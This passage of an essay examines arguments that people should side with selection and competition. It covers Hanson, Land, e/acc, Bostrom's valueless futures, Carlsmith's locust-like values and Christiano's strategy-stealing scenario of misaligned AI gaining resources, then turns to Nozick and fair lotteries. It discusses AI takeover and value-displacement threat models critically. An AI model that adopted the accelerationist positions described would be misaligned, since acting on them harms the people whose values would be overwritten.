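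But even if Street is entirely right, her argument doesn't support siding with selection. The claim that winning is good regardless of what anyone thinks is itself a realist claim, so her argument counts against it too. Street concluded that value depends on the attitudes of the creatures who value things. On a view like hers, people's reasons come from what they care about, including what their attitudes commit them to on reflection, and few people care about their number of descendants above everything else. If she is right, though, we also can't argue that we should protect our present values because they track a truth independent of us.

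### Cultural drift

Since 2024, Hanson has given a more practical reason to care about selection, one that applies even to people who don't identify with it. He introduces it in an interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, by observing that people discover by old age that the world around them changes, not only in its houses and gadgets but also in its apparently deepest values.

Hanson uses "cultural drift" to mean change in shared norms that selection between cultures no longer corrects. He credits human progress to people's ability to copy one another's behaviour, which lets natural selection work on habits. In a passage quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he says this process needs enough variety and enough selection pressure, relative to how fast the environment changes and how fast culture drifts on its own. He thinks technology still gets enough of both. One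 farmer can try a new plough and the neighbours can look at the crop, but a whole community shares a norm about marriage, so selection tests it properly only when communities grow or die because of it.

Hanson thinks that test has nearly stopped. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a single dominant culture among the world's elites. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, an outline of a talk he gave in 2024, points out that famine and war have also become rarer. Norms now change faster than before, largely because activists campaign to change them. These campaigns compete, but Hanson doubts that the winners are the ones that help a culture last. He projects from current trends that world population and the economy will peak and shrink, innovation will stop, and insular, fertile groups like the Amish will perhaps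 replace the present civilisation. He concedes that this projection is naive and not very likely, but thinks it likelier than any other specific scenario.

His main remedy is to steer culture deliberately. People would first have to learn how to manage it, perhaps by practising on companies, which he says now lose value mainly through cultural decay. They would also need governments that better achieve the goals people set for them. He suggests for-profit government or futarchy, his scheme for choosing policies by what betting markets predict. The hardest step would be to value adaptiveness, or a goal that stands in for it, such as an early date for a million people living in space. He would also let capitalism run much more of life, including fertility and government, because he considers it the most powerful means of adaptation. Lately he has become somewhat more hopeful that AI could solve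 the problem, if it reaches broadly human level before civilisation declines.

When a reader asked what standard could make a culture maladaptive, Hanson replied that a lineage without adaptive behaviour soon ceases to exist, so anyone with goals for their long-term lineage has to care about adaptiveness. This is a better argument than the one from origins. It applies even to people who have no wish to win anything, such as someone who loves open inquiry, a feature of modern civilisation that Hanson would like to save, because open inquiry will last only if the society that practises it does. But breathing is also necessary for almost everything people want to do, and nobody tries to breathe as much as possible. A lover of open inquiry needs a society adaptive enough to survive, and whether that society could stop there depends on how fiercely its rivals compete.

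The history behind the argument is open to dispute. Some of Hanson's readers think prosperity has allowed people to drop irrational norms that were useful only in harsh conditions, which would make much of the drift an improvement. Others say the internet is creating new subcultures faster than the old ones merge. One pointed out that millions of migrants freely choose to join the modern culture. That is good evidence that people like living in it, but a pleasant culture can still fail to replace its members.

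The most damaging objection is that "adaptive" means different things for different groups. A firm adapts by making profits, a culture by winning and keeping members, and a family line by having children. Rich capitalist countries tend to have low birth rates, so the capitalism that Hanson recommends has so far coincided with the decline he fears. He argues that capitalism changed the parts of life it runs too fast for the other parts to keep up, and he proposes, among other things, that investors pay parents to raise profitable children. That might well raise the birth rate, but it would also select for whatever makes children profitable to investors, which may differ from what parents want for them.

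Hanson also concludes that our shared values are not so precious, because they have been drifting, and a world government that suppressed competition in their name seems bad to him. There may be good reasons to fear such a government, but this argument is harder to accept, because how fast a value changes doesn't show how much it is worth. Opposition to slavery spread quickly by historical standards, and it would be odd to value it less for that reason.

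### Are machines our descendants?

Hanson's readiness to count machines as descendants has led to a charge of inconsistency. In 2012 he responded to a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who feared that advanced AI would destroy what people value unless its makers gave it the right goals. His response was later reposted on an online forum as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*. Hanson replaced the words for machines in a passage from the chapter with "descendants" and argued that the worry had little to do with AI. He said that human capacities and values both change faster than they used to, so older people share more of their lives with younger and more powerful generations whose values they dislike. Parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success. Hanson called people who would hold back progress until they could lock in the values of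 all future generations "value totalitarians", though he granted that their approach deserved consideration.

A reader of *Which Of Your Origins Are You?* thought such views on AI clashed with the post. How could it be right to prefer the values of one's own genes and culture to other human values, but wrong to oppose a world where machines overwrite all human values?

The two positions are consistent only if the machines carry on the line. A person whose core aim is to win at selection should be delighted if machines are our descendants but appalled if they are rivals, so the answer depends on what makes a machine a descendant. A machine that learned its habits from people might count as a cultural descendant. But the person who reposted the 2012 response noted that someone could also call a computer virus or a nuclear weapon our child, and that Hanson needs an argument that AI resembles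 descendants in the ways that matter. New generations have seldom had both the power and the desire to exterminate their parents, and another commenter thought the quarrels between human generations were trivial compared with a disagreement over whether to turn the Earth and its occupants into computing hardware.

Hanson also compared strict control of an AI's values to brainwashing children. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the makers of a mind determine its values whether or not they do so carefully. His warning against value totalitarians also seems to conflict with his later plan to steer culture towards adaptation. He could reply that he objects to one central power dictating values, and that many competing groups steering towards survival would dictate much less, but people in those groups who wanted something else might not feel much freer.

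### Land and the pill

Land's view doesn't depend on the machines being anyone's descendants. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, an article on his philosophy, traces his idea of capital as an artificial intelligence alien to humanity back to Kant and other sources. It also shows how he drew on the French theorists Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who had asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or go further in its direction and "accelerate the process". According to e-flux's *Escape Velocities*, Deleuze and Guattari eventually advised caution, while Land favoured acceleration without limit.

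It can be hard to tell whether Land is predicting this process or recommending it. In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Vincent Lê says that people often ask him whether he is for what such theories describe, and that he tends to dismiss the question as not really the point. Land agrees. But just before that, Land had called himself the brother of some Marxists who want to accelerate capitalism because they expect it to make human labour obsolete. Land expects it to lead somewhere else, but he still counted them as allies because they would speed it up, which means he is for the process.

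Land gives his reasons in short essays on his blog, *Xenosystems*. One starts from an argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that almost any advanced AI would protect itself, acquire resources and use them efficiently, whatever its final goal was. Most people who accept this argument regard such drives as means. Land thinks that every final value nature has produced began as a means and grew into an end, and that these drives, above all the drive to become more intelligent, are the only real ends. Lê similarly describes capitalism as a system in which competition forces producers to put most of their profits into better means of production, until improving those means becomes an end in itself.

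Land therefore opposes the orthogonality thesis, made famous by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Omohundro's drives don't refute the thesis, because agents with different final goals can share them, just as nearly all travellers need money wherever they are going. Land could answer that in a long enough contest, the travellers who stop to look at things will lose to those who only collect money. That is Hanson's forecast with intelligence in place of descendants, and it gives no reason to hope that the collectors win.

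Nick Land's essay "Will-to-Think" argues for trusting intelligence over one's current values. In an older thought experiment, Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he can foresee the killings and is against them. In Land's version, the pill makes Gandhi vastly more intelligent but may also revise his values, perhaps radically, in ways he can't foresee without taking it. Land calls taking the pill the will-to-think. Refusing it means trusting something above intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing. Land considers this self-defeating because anyone who thinks about whether to trust thought is already trusting it.

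Gandhi has more choices than that, as one commenter pointed out. He could look for ways to become more intelligent that carry less risk to his values, or first try to work out what preserving a value means. He can also refuse without distrusting thought. Imagine a drug that doubles a judge's powers of reasoning but corrupts one in five of the people who take it. A judge who turned it down after careful thought would be relying on her own reasoning to decide that the drug was untrustworthy. Land's argument needs a further premise, that greater intelligence reliably brings better values, and anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis will deny it.

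One defender offered some evidence for the premise by comparing a thermostat, a mosquito, a rat, a chimpanzee and a human being. The desire for complexity seems to grow with intelligence across this list, and nobody would want to live under the moral code of the less intelligent members. But the list is weak evidence about minds with a different origin, because it is short, all the animals on it share one evolutionary history, and a human being drew it up with human beings near the top.

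A more modest version of Land's view is harder to reject. Unexamined values are too vague to apply to a strange future, so anyone who wants a view about that future must think and be ready to change their mind. Most of Land's critics could agree, since someone who thinks a question through can stop at any step that looks wrong, whereas Gandhi's pill would change his values all at once.

Another of Land's defenders has claimed that a universe organised around ever-increasing intelligence is the only kind we know of that can generate new value, while a universe of paperclips would be "dead residue". Asked what "value" meant, the defender said it meant that the universe contained interesting things, as judged by the most intelligent agent available. On that definition, growing intelligence is guaranteed to produce value as long as the most intelligent agent is interested in something, and a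 universe full of paperclips would be valuable if that agent found them fascinating. If instead some independent standard makes the new things good, then intelligence is valuable as a means to them, even if it is their only source. Its supporters should therefore want to know whether it will keep producing them, because it would lose that value if it stopped.

In "Hell-Baked", Land embraces the label Social Darwinist and writes that "everything of value has been built in Hell". He means that only the culling of countless creatures has produced anything complex, and that whatever escapes the culling degenerates. This is a grim but largely fair description of how eyes and brains evolved. It doesn't follow that everything good must keep coming about the same way. One critic replied that people also vary and select ideas in their heads, where they can reject a bad idea without dying from it.

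### Effective accelerationism

In 2022, a group of people on the internet turned similar ideas into a more cheerful movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who wrote under the name Beff Jezos, and another founder known as Bayeslord set out its principles in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from thermodynamics and, drawing on the physicist Jeremy England, argue that matter tends to organise itself into forms that are better at capturing and using free energy, the energy available to do work. They see life and intelligent civilisation as products of this tendency and want people to embrace it as the "will of the universe". They say they have no particular allegiance to biology as the basis of intelligence.

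This extends the argument from origins to physics. If people should identify with selection because it made them, they could just as well identify with the physics that made selection possible, and Hanson's argument contains no reason to stop at selection. But physics offers even less guidance than selection does, since a forest fire and a city both use up free energy and obey the second law of thermodynamics. It is also unclear why a law of nature would need supporters. If the universe is bound to produce larger and smarter civilisations, it will do so without their help, and if it only tends to produce them, that tendency alone is no reason to help.

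Besides energy use, the founders want consciousness and intelligence to flourish and spread to the stars, and they trust technology and markets to make that happen. Many people who don't care about thermodynamics share that hope, and they would want to know whether the winners of an unrestrained competition would be conscious.

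## When does selection stop favouring what people value?

Whether the winners of an unrestrained competition would be conscious depends on whether consciousness helps them win. The same is true of friendship, leisure and anything else people hope the future will contain. Selection has favoured some of these for a very long time, but only because their advantages outweighed their disadvantages, and a change in circumstances can reverse that.

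### What selection does to a valued trait

The wolves in the first section passed on their leg length exactly, so a short form of Price's equation was enough for them. The full form has a second term:

$$\Delta \bar{x} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, x)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta x)}{\bar{w}}$$

The first term is the one that applied to the wolves. Biologists call *w* fitness. The second term covers changes between parents and offspring. Δ*x* is the difference between a parent and its offspring, and E is an average over all the parents. *Price's equation made clear* calls the two terms selection and transmission. The offspring need not be children. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* points out that the equation covers learning and culture as well as genes.

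Selection favours a valued trait when the trait's covariance with fitness is positive and works against it when the covariance is negative. Even a harmless trait can have a negative covariance if it brings in less than rivals get from the same resources.

A hypothetical population has two ways of life. People of type A spend part of what they have on music, holidays and care for the old, and their numbers grow by 3 per cent a generation. People of type B spend nothing on these and grow by 5 per cent. Type A starts with 99 per cent of the population. If every A scores 1 and every B scores 0, the average score is A's share of the population. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* scores individuals with and without a gene in the same way.

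At the start, the covariance between score and fitness is 0.99 × 0.01 × (1.03 − 1.05), or −0.000198. Mean fitness is 1.0302, so A's share falls by about 0.02 percentage points in the first generation, too little to notice. The decline speeds up as B's share grows, and when the two types are equally common, A loses almost half a percentage point a generation.

| Generation | Size of A | Size of B | A's share |
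|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 239 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 50% |
| 478 | 135 million | 13.4 billion | 1% |

The types are equally numerous after about 239 generations, though A has grown about 1,170-fold. After another 239 or so, A makes up 1 per cent of the population, although its numbers have never fallen from one generation to the next.

So far every child has kept its parents' way of life, so the second term has been zero. If one in a hundred of A's children took up B's way of life, A's share would fall by a further percentage point in the first generation, about fifty times the loss from selection. Conversion can also help A. Once the two types are equally common, A's share could hold steady if about one in a hundred of B's children joined A and none of A's left. A culture with few children can therefore survive for a long time by converting other people's children. But the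 B families that lose the fewest children to A will spread within B, so the conversions may not continue.

### When the total cannot grow

A's falling share matters more if total resources are limited. Without a limit, it might not matter much, because A's members would be more numerous than ever and could ignore their neighbours. Suppose instead that growth stops at generation 239, when the two types together number 232,000, and that the limit holds both back in the same proportion. A can then keep its numbers only by keeping its share, which is falling. It shrinks by about 1 per cent in the next generation. After another 239 generations it has gone from 116,000 to about 2,300, and a little over 400 generations after the limit took hold, it is smaller than it was at the beginning.

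Some limit on population growth looks hard to avoid. Bostrom (2004) points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* that even if civilisation spread in every direction at the speed of light, its resources would grow only polynomially, at a rate proportional to the square of the time elapsed. An unchecked population grows exponentially, and exponential growth eventually overtakes any polynomial growth.

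Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they keep consciousness and do things for their own enjoyment. He distinguishes two senses in which rivals might outcompete them. The eudaemonic agents could lose their resources and die out, or they could keep their numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrinks. He thinks even the second would be a disaster, because their faster-growing rivals would consume space, sunlight and matter that the eudaemonic agents would have put to better use. He is comparing the outcome with what might have been, but someone who compares A with its own past might be quite content with a 1,170-fold gain, provided that B never takes A's resources.

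### Mindless outsourcers and endless work

Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution will keep leading to good things because it has so far. He suspects that this record is weaker evidence than it seems. If life died out on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, before anything there could wonder about its origins, the inhabitants of the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken rise from simple cells to intelligent creatures, just as people on Earth do. They would see that record whether the odds had been good or terrible, so they can't infer the odds from it. Even if the rise had been nearly inevitable, it might still stop.

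He goes on to describe two futures, which he doesn't predict, to show that intelligence and complexity could keep increasing while everything people value disappears.

The first begins with mind uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as software. Uploaded people can copy themselves, and engineers learn to separate a mind into modules and connect modules from different minds. Uploads then have little reason to do their own arithmetic, choose their own words or eventually make their own decisions, because they can rent modules that do these things better. Those who still do everything themselves are less efficient and lose out over time. The result may be an immensely productive economy of modules in which nobody is conscious.

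Bostrom objects to this world because there is nobody in it for whom anything goes well or badly. We don't usually suppose that a corporation has feelings beyond those of the people in it, and this world would have only corporations. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he called such a society a "Disneyland without children". He doesn't object to machines as such, since he thinks a mind running on silicon could matter as much as one made of neurons. *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), a blog post written by someone partway through the book, places the image in a future where billions or trillions of digital agents compete close to subsistence, and says that Hanson takes a milder view of that future.

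In the second scenario the workers stay conscious but have nothing to enjoy. People like jokes, sex, sport and conversation because these tastes helped their ancestors reproduce. Under other conditions the fittest creature might be one that does dull work without a break, for the sake of "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

The outsourcing scenario assumes that modules work well separately. But a mathematics module might work well only with a particular language module, and both only with a particular decision-maker, in which case the most efficient unit might be about as large and integrated as a human mind. Bostrom admits this is possible but sees no strong reason to expect it, because human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons. What evidence we have comes from those brains, so it is hard to be confident either way. The second scenario makes fewer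 technical assumptions and relies on ordinary economics, since an employer choosing between otherwise equal workers already has some reason to prefer one who never wants a holiday.

### Peacock tails

Evolution has produced many traits that look useless. A peacock's tail is heavy and conspicuous, yet peahens prefer males with splendid ones. The usual explanation is that only a healthy male can survive with such a handicap, so the tail is a hard-to-fake signal of health. Human music, wit and dancing may have begun as similar signals. Perhaps future creatures would keep them, or even consciousness, because they advertise some other valuable trait.

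Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that selection will keep favouring displays that people value. First, many showy displays serve to attract mates, and uploads could reproduce without mates. Second, future creatures may have ways to prove their quality that use fewer resources. A bank already judges a borrower's wealth by statements and certificates rather than by a watch, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make most display unnecessary. Third, a costly display may have no value in itself, as when rival Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest publicly destroyed vast amounts of wealth in potlatch ceremonies.

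The peacock shows that creatures help to decide what counts as fit. Selection favours long tails because peahens like them, and if people kept choosing funny partners and kind colleagues, it would keep favouring humour and kindness. But those preferences have to survive selection too. A peahen that prefers long tails gets healthy chicks, while an employer who prefers witty accountants may only end up paying more for accounting.

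### The rise of agriculture

Competition may already have overridden choice when farming spread, an example Guive Assadi uses in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*. Farmers get more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers do, so farming societies could support more people. When growing populations led the two to fight over land, the farmers tended to win. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die, and after thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer.

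Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they replaced. The writer Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that nobody chose it, so it wasn't a mistake. A band that preferred foraging could keep foraging, but it couldn't stop its neighbours from planting crops and having more children. Assadi offers this as a plausible reading of the archaeological and genetic evidence, and the argument loses its force if most foragers took up farming because they liked it.

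Agriculture eventually made cities, printing and anaesthetics possible, and many people alive today would not give those up to live by hunting. Assadi can accept this, because he defines an evolutionary future as one where competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, and he doesn't say that such a future must be bad. But farmers waited some ten thousand years for the industrial revolution to change their circumstances. If technology eventually stops advancing, whatever way of life is then most competitive could last indefinitely, because no later revolution would replace it. Competition may also change what people want, so that people who eventually gain the power to choose would choose what competition has led them to like.

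This danger is easy to underestimate today because many countries keep practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage. Assadi's example, which he admits is controversial, is that many of them restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Countries can keep such practices because incomes are far above subsistence and technology changes too quickly for any single set of institutions to displace the rest.

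Both conditions could end. Bostrom notes that incomes have risen because economies have grown faster than populations, which depends on people wanting fewer children than they could have and on children taking a long time to grow up. Some groups already lack the first restraint. The Hutterites, a religious community that rejects birth control, averaged about nine children per woman in the research he cites. Uploads would remove the second restraint, because a copy is an adult at once and a population of them could double in days. No economy could grow that fast, so average income would fall until most uploads could barely afford to exist. An A who spent anything on music would then be spending what it needed to survive.

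### Contests that agreement can cure

Farmers and foragers wanted different things, but often all the competitors dislike what competition is doing to them. In his July 2025 talk "Can Goodness Compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates these two problems, which he thinks people too often treat as one.

In a negative-sum contest, competition leaves every participant worse off than some other available arrangement would. Two countries that fear each other build large arsenals when both would have preferred small ones and lower taxes. Neither can safely disarm alone, but both would gain from a treaty they could rely on. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about such cases, because nobody wants the waste and better technology may make promises easier to enforce. The practical difficulty may still be severe. Foragers and farmers, for example, could not have made a binding agreement across a continent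 even if they had all wanted one.

An agreement also gives the parties only what they already want. An audience member suggested that markets reward goodness, because firms compete to satisfy people's preferences. Carlsmith answered that markets satisfy the preferences of whoever can pay. Unconscious machines that wanted only staples and paperclips could trade with each other to their mutual advantage, without waste, and fill the world with staples and paperclips.

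The harder problem arises when good values lose to other values even though nobody is wasting anything. That possibility depends on whether people with good values can do whatever their rivals do.

### Copying the winner

The strategy-stealing assumption is the claim that people can copy whatever strategy AI systems use to gain influence. The name comes from game theory, where some proofs show that the second player has no winning strategy because the first player could copy it. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano imagines that AI systems with bad goals hold 1 per cent of the world's resources and people hold 99 per cent. If people split into 99 equal groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI systems, then all hundred parties are in the same position and should expect equal shares, so humanity as a whole would expect to keep its 99 per cent.

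Type A also started with 99 per cent and ended with 1. It lost because it spent on music in every generation while B reinvested everything. If A had copied B, growing by 5 per cent until the limit and only then turning to music, it would have reached the limit with 99 per cent. But someone who values music *now* would have to give up a great deal of it. The earlier generations of A would live exactly like B, which may be a large sacrifice if there are hundreds of them. A would also still have to hold on to what it has once it started spending.

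The strategy doesn't require A's members to do the work themselves. Carlsmith distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents supply the values, and the children are what the parents value. He is confident that, at the limit of technology, biological human beings will be hopelessly uncompetitive as workers. Human values could still be competitive, because highly competitive machines might work on their behalf. He finds this picture strange in several ways. It assumes that people have learned how to give machines the goals they intend, which lets him ask whether good values would be at a disadvantage even then.

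### Locust-like values

Carlsmith's main reason to think selection might stop favouring what people value is the possibility of what he calls locust-like values. Agents with these values aim only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Someone who wants paperclips has a reason to save resources to make paperclips later. An agent with locust-like values has no such reason, and might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster.

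A person with good values could copy the locusts and burn the galaxy, but would then have nowhere left for anyone to live. Strategy stealing works when the winning strategy leaves resources to use afterwards, and if locusts won, they would do it by leaving none. An agreement not to burn the galaxy wouldn't help either, because such agreements work between parties who want to use the galaxy, and locusts want to burn it. Likewise, a locust that likes building weapons gains nothing from a treaty that limits them.

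How much burning a galaxy would help locusts spread faster is a question about physics, and Carlsmith doesn't claim to know the answer. A ship already travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light can go only about 1 per cent faster, however much it burns. If ordinary colonists can get that close to the limit using few resources, locusts would gain very little by burning more.

He lists other ways that copying a rival might fail. Some people will not lie or steal even to win, and a rival without such scruples has more options. The winning strategy might itself involve suffering or tyranny, so that adopting it would defeat the purpose. He points out that the success of liberal societies, though some comfort, covers only about a century and is little guide to political arrangements that nobody has tried. People who care about frail human bodies have to defend them, which a rival without bodies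 does not. A parent who doesn't mind what their descendants value saves the effort of making sure. Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion, and a group that never stops to ask whether it is making a terrible mistake will move faster than one that does.

One commenter on the talk thought two further cases could be about as serious. The first is a race to launch space probes, which would favour whoever thinks least before launching. The second is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space that would spread and destroy everything it reached. If it can be triggered, a group with very few resources could ruin the future for everyone unless someone policed everywhere to prevent it.

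Carlsmith concedes that the locusts are a slightly unfair example, because he can choose any values as the rival and it would be very surprising if none had an advantage over good ones. Only some possible values arise in real competition, and the locusts' may never be among them. A bad rival may also have scruples or vulnerable dependants of its own. There is also no single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. These points make the pure locust less alarming, but competition could still push values towards the locust's. Someone who starts to value growth a little for its own sake may gain a slight edge over someone who values it only as a means, and a 2 per cent edge was enough for B.

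### Burning the cosmic commons

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) gives the best-developed model of such a push, asking what a long race to colonise space would select for. Colonists land at an oasis, which could be a star or any other concentration of resources, build an economy there and launch seeds towards further oases. Whoever arrives first keeps the oasis, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce property rights against ships moving at a large fraction of the speed of light.

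Let *d* be the distance a seed travels, *T* the time between the founding of one colony and the next, and *G* the number of a colony's seeds that can be expected to survive the journey. At the very front, where there are empty oases for everyone, the strategy that wins is the one that solves

$$\max \frac{d}{T} \quad \text{subject to} \quad G \geq 1$$

Suppose that, on average, three seeds from each colony at the front survived. Some of their descendants could launch a little earlier or fly a little farther, lose more seeds on the way, and still replace themselves while pulling ahead to become the new front. This continues until only one seed from each colony survives on average. There is then no surplus left to trade for speed, so a colony that uses any resources on music falls behind.

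Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. He was trying to explain why we see no aliens and so many unused stars, and he did not claim that the race would be good. Carlsmith treats it as a standard negative-sum contest, since all the colonists might prefer to go slower. But if the race selects for colonists who care only about staying in front, it may become a contest with locusts, and by then nobody at the front will want an agreement to slow down.

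The model needs colonists with varied values, enough independence to act on them, and enough generations for selection to sort them. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) gave similar assumptions at least a 5 per cent chance of applying well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questions whether there would be enough generations. Hanson's colonists travel in short hops, but a civilisation that made very long ones would need few generations and only limited resources. In the earlier example, A would still have 98.8 per cent of the population after ten generations.

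Even a fierce race among colonists might affect only the front. Wei Dai raised this objection on a mailing list, suggesting that each region would concentrate its resources on its border and leave the interior relatively untouched. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) doubted that the interior would stay untouched for long, though he said someone would have to build a model to find out. By 2008 he had more to say in favour of Dai's objection. If he is right, colonists who have fallen far behind could stop racing and settle, and a few of them would be enough to fill a dead region with life. The race would select against settling only weakly, because diverting a tiny amount of resources at the rear hardly slows the front.

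This concession matters because most of the colonised universe would eventually lie behind the front. But the outcome there need not be good, since Hanson expects the settlers' character to be more or less arbitrary, and they would start with whatever the racers had left them.

### Can the settlers hold what they have?

Settlers whose values use up resources are safe only if they can defend themselves. Hanson assumes that they can, since sending a ship able to conquer a developed oasis would take far more resources than the oasis was worth. He is less sure about long-range weapons, which might need few resources to destroy an oasis without capturing it.

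Assadi gives a precedent from Earth. Farmers displaced foragers on the major continents, but for a long time they had no ships that could reach the remotest islands. The sea protected foragers there until navigation improved, and some of the Andamanese, in the Indian Ocean, still live by hunting and gathering. In space, the expansion of the universe should cut groups of galaxies off from one another in tens of billions of years, and no later invention is likely to reconnect them. Assadi thinks it is unclear whether technology will favour defence or attack before then.

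A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage at perhaps 80 per cent, and concluded that leaving locusts completely alone would lose only about 20 per cent of the future's value in expectation. Carlsmith had said in the talk that people often tell him they are confident defence has the advantage, and he seemed surprised that anyone could be. The calculation also omits territory that nobody holds yet, which is most of the universe. Defence protects only what a group already has, so if locusts reach the empty galaxies first, good values could end up with a small part of the universe even if they never lose any territory.

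### Would a world of locusts be worthless?

Carlsmith thinks the word "locust" may be unfair to the winners. They would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and outwit each other, so at least the successful ones would probably be highly intelligent. We understand so little about consciousness that we can't rule out that every mind able to model itself and the world is conscious. If so, a world of locusts would be full of conscious beings, and Bostrom would be wrong to think that his outsourcers could lack consciousness.

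Carlsmith is more doubtful about the rest. Pleasure might come with getting what one wants, but he finds this less convincing. Some people see beauty in anything that works well, such as a gazelle, and he answers that missiles are not very beautiful. Equals benefit from cooperating, so something like friendship might survive, but this gives nobody a reason to be kind to the weak. Price's prospector got his silver only because it lay with the gold, and more generally, selecting hard for only one of two things that usually occur together tends to separate them.

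A world of locusts might at least be varied. Continuing competition could make it more like an ecosystem, with new strategies always displacing old ones, than the usual picture of a valueless future, in which one thing is copied without end. Carlsmith suggests that we might feel about such a world as people now feel about nature, which some admire and others think contains far too much suffering. He still thinks nobody should simply let competition run unconstrained, because the result could plausibly be really bad. He also thinks the best futures would require limits on competition, despite the dangers posed by whoever imposes them.

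## Can a process have value of its own when its result is bad?

If a world of locusts turned out as badly as Carlsmith fears, the retired poet who loves the poetry prize for its own sake could admit that the world was bad and still think it worth something that its inhabitants had won an open contest. Several philosophers and economists have defended similar claims about property, lotteries and markets. A puzzle in the theory of knowledge seems to count against these claims, because it suggests that coming from a good source does not make a result any better.

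### A quarter for Wilt Chamberlain

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that whether a distribution of property is just depends on how people came to have what they have. He called this a historical principle and contrasted it with end-state principles, under which only the pattern of holdings at a given moment matters. If one neighbour has ten units and the other has five, swapping their holdings makes no difference to justice under an end-state principle. Nozick objected that we judge whether a murderer's imprisonment is just by what he did, not by comparing his comforts with other people's.

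Nozick's theory is historical. A person is entitled to something if they justly acquired it when nobody owned it, or if someone entitled to it gave or sold it to them. A further principle covers the repair of past injustices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he combined this doctrine with a critique of end-state and patterned views. A patterned view ties people's shares to something like need or merit.

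His most famous example starts from whatever distribution the reader thinks is just, such as equal shares for everyone. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket to his team's home games. A million people come to see him over the season, and he ends up with $250,000, more than anyone else has. But the fans were entitled to their quarters and chose to spend them on basketball, and the people who stayed at home still have everything they started with. Nozick concludes that the new distribution is also just. Anyone who wants to keep shares equal will have to keep forbidding such payments or taking the money back.

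The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected in 1977 that the people who stayed at home may have lost something. What someone can do with their share depends partly on how much others have, and a very rich man may gain power over people who never bought a ticket, including people not yet born. Each fan agreed only to pay a quarter for a game and was not deciding whether to have a society with a very rich man in it.

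Even if Nozick can answer Cohen, his conclusion is only about who may keep what. Suppose the residents of a town spend so much on basketball that nobody pays for the clinic, and it closes. If they all acted within their rights, Nozick would call the resulting distribution just, but he could still think the town had become a worse place to live. In his theory, rights are limits on what people may do to one another, not goods to be added to a total.

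Nozick therefore gives supporters of competition a reason to let a bad winner keep what it won, but not a reason to be glad that it won. Even that reason has limits, since Nozick denied that someone could appropriate the only water hole in a desert and charge what they liked, and he left open whether people may violate rights to prevent a moral catastrophe. It also applies only if every step was just, and few long contests in history have been free of theft and conquest.

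### Tossing a coin for a kidney

A fair lottery is a stronger candidate for a process that makes things go better. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Ben, who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. The doctor can toss a coin or give the kidney to Ann. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) uses a case like this to introduce an argument from the economist Peter Diamond's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967).

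| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss for it | Ann gets the kidney | Ben gets the kidney |
| Give it to Ann | Ann gets the kidney | Ann gets the kidney |

Many people think the doctor should toss the coin, but it is hard to see from the table why that would be better, since in every cell one patient gets the kidney and the other goes without. Diamond was criticising John Harsanyi, who had derived a form of utilitarianism from principles of rational choice under uncertainty. Bradley and Stefánsson explain that such derivations need a principle called State Dominance, which implies that two options are equally good if they lead to equally good outcomes however the world turns out. If a patient with the kidney scores 1 and a patient without it scores 0, every cell adds up to 1, so by State Dominance the coin toss makes no difference. Diamond thought the toss did make a difference, because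 it gives both patients what he called a "fair shake".

A coin toss can also be useful, since it keeps doctors from favouring their friends and may stop the loser from complaining. But suppose this doctor has no friends among the patients, and neither patient will ever learn how she decided. Tossing the coin still seems better, which suggests that people value the fair chance itself.

Bradley and Stefánsson prefer a theory in which people can value chances for their own sake. Suppose the kidney is worth 10 to either patient, and a half chance of it is worth 6 rather than 5. The toss is then worth 12 to the two patients together, while giving the kidney to Ann is worth 10. This makes the preference for the toss consistent, though it doesn't show that anyone ought to value chances this way.

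A fair chance also seems to matter after the result is known. In 1989 the economist Mark Machina told a story about a mother with one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than choose between them, so she tosses one, and her daughter wins. Her son asks her to toss again, since she has just said she prefers a toss to giving the treat to his sister. She answers that he has had his chance. If a chance mattered only before the coin landed, the boy would have a good argument, and his mother would have to toss again after every result.

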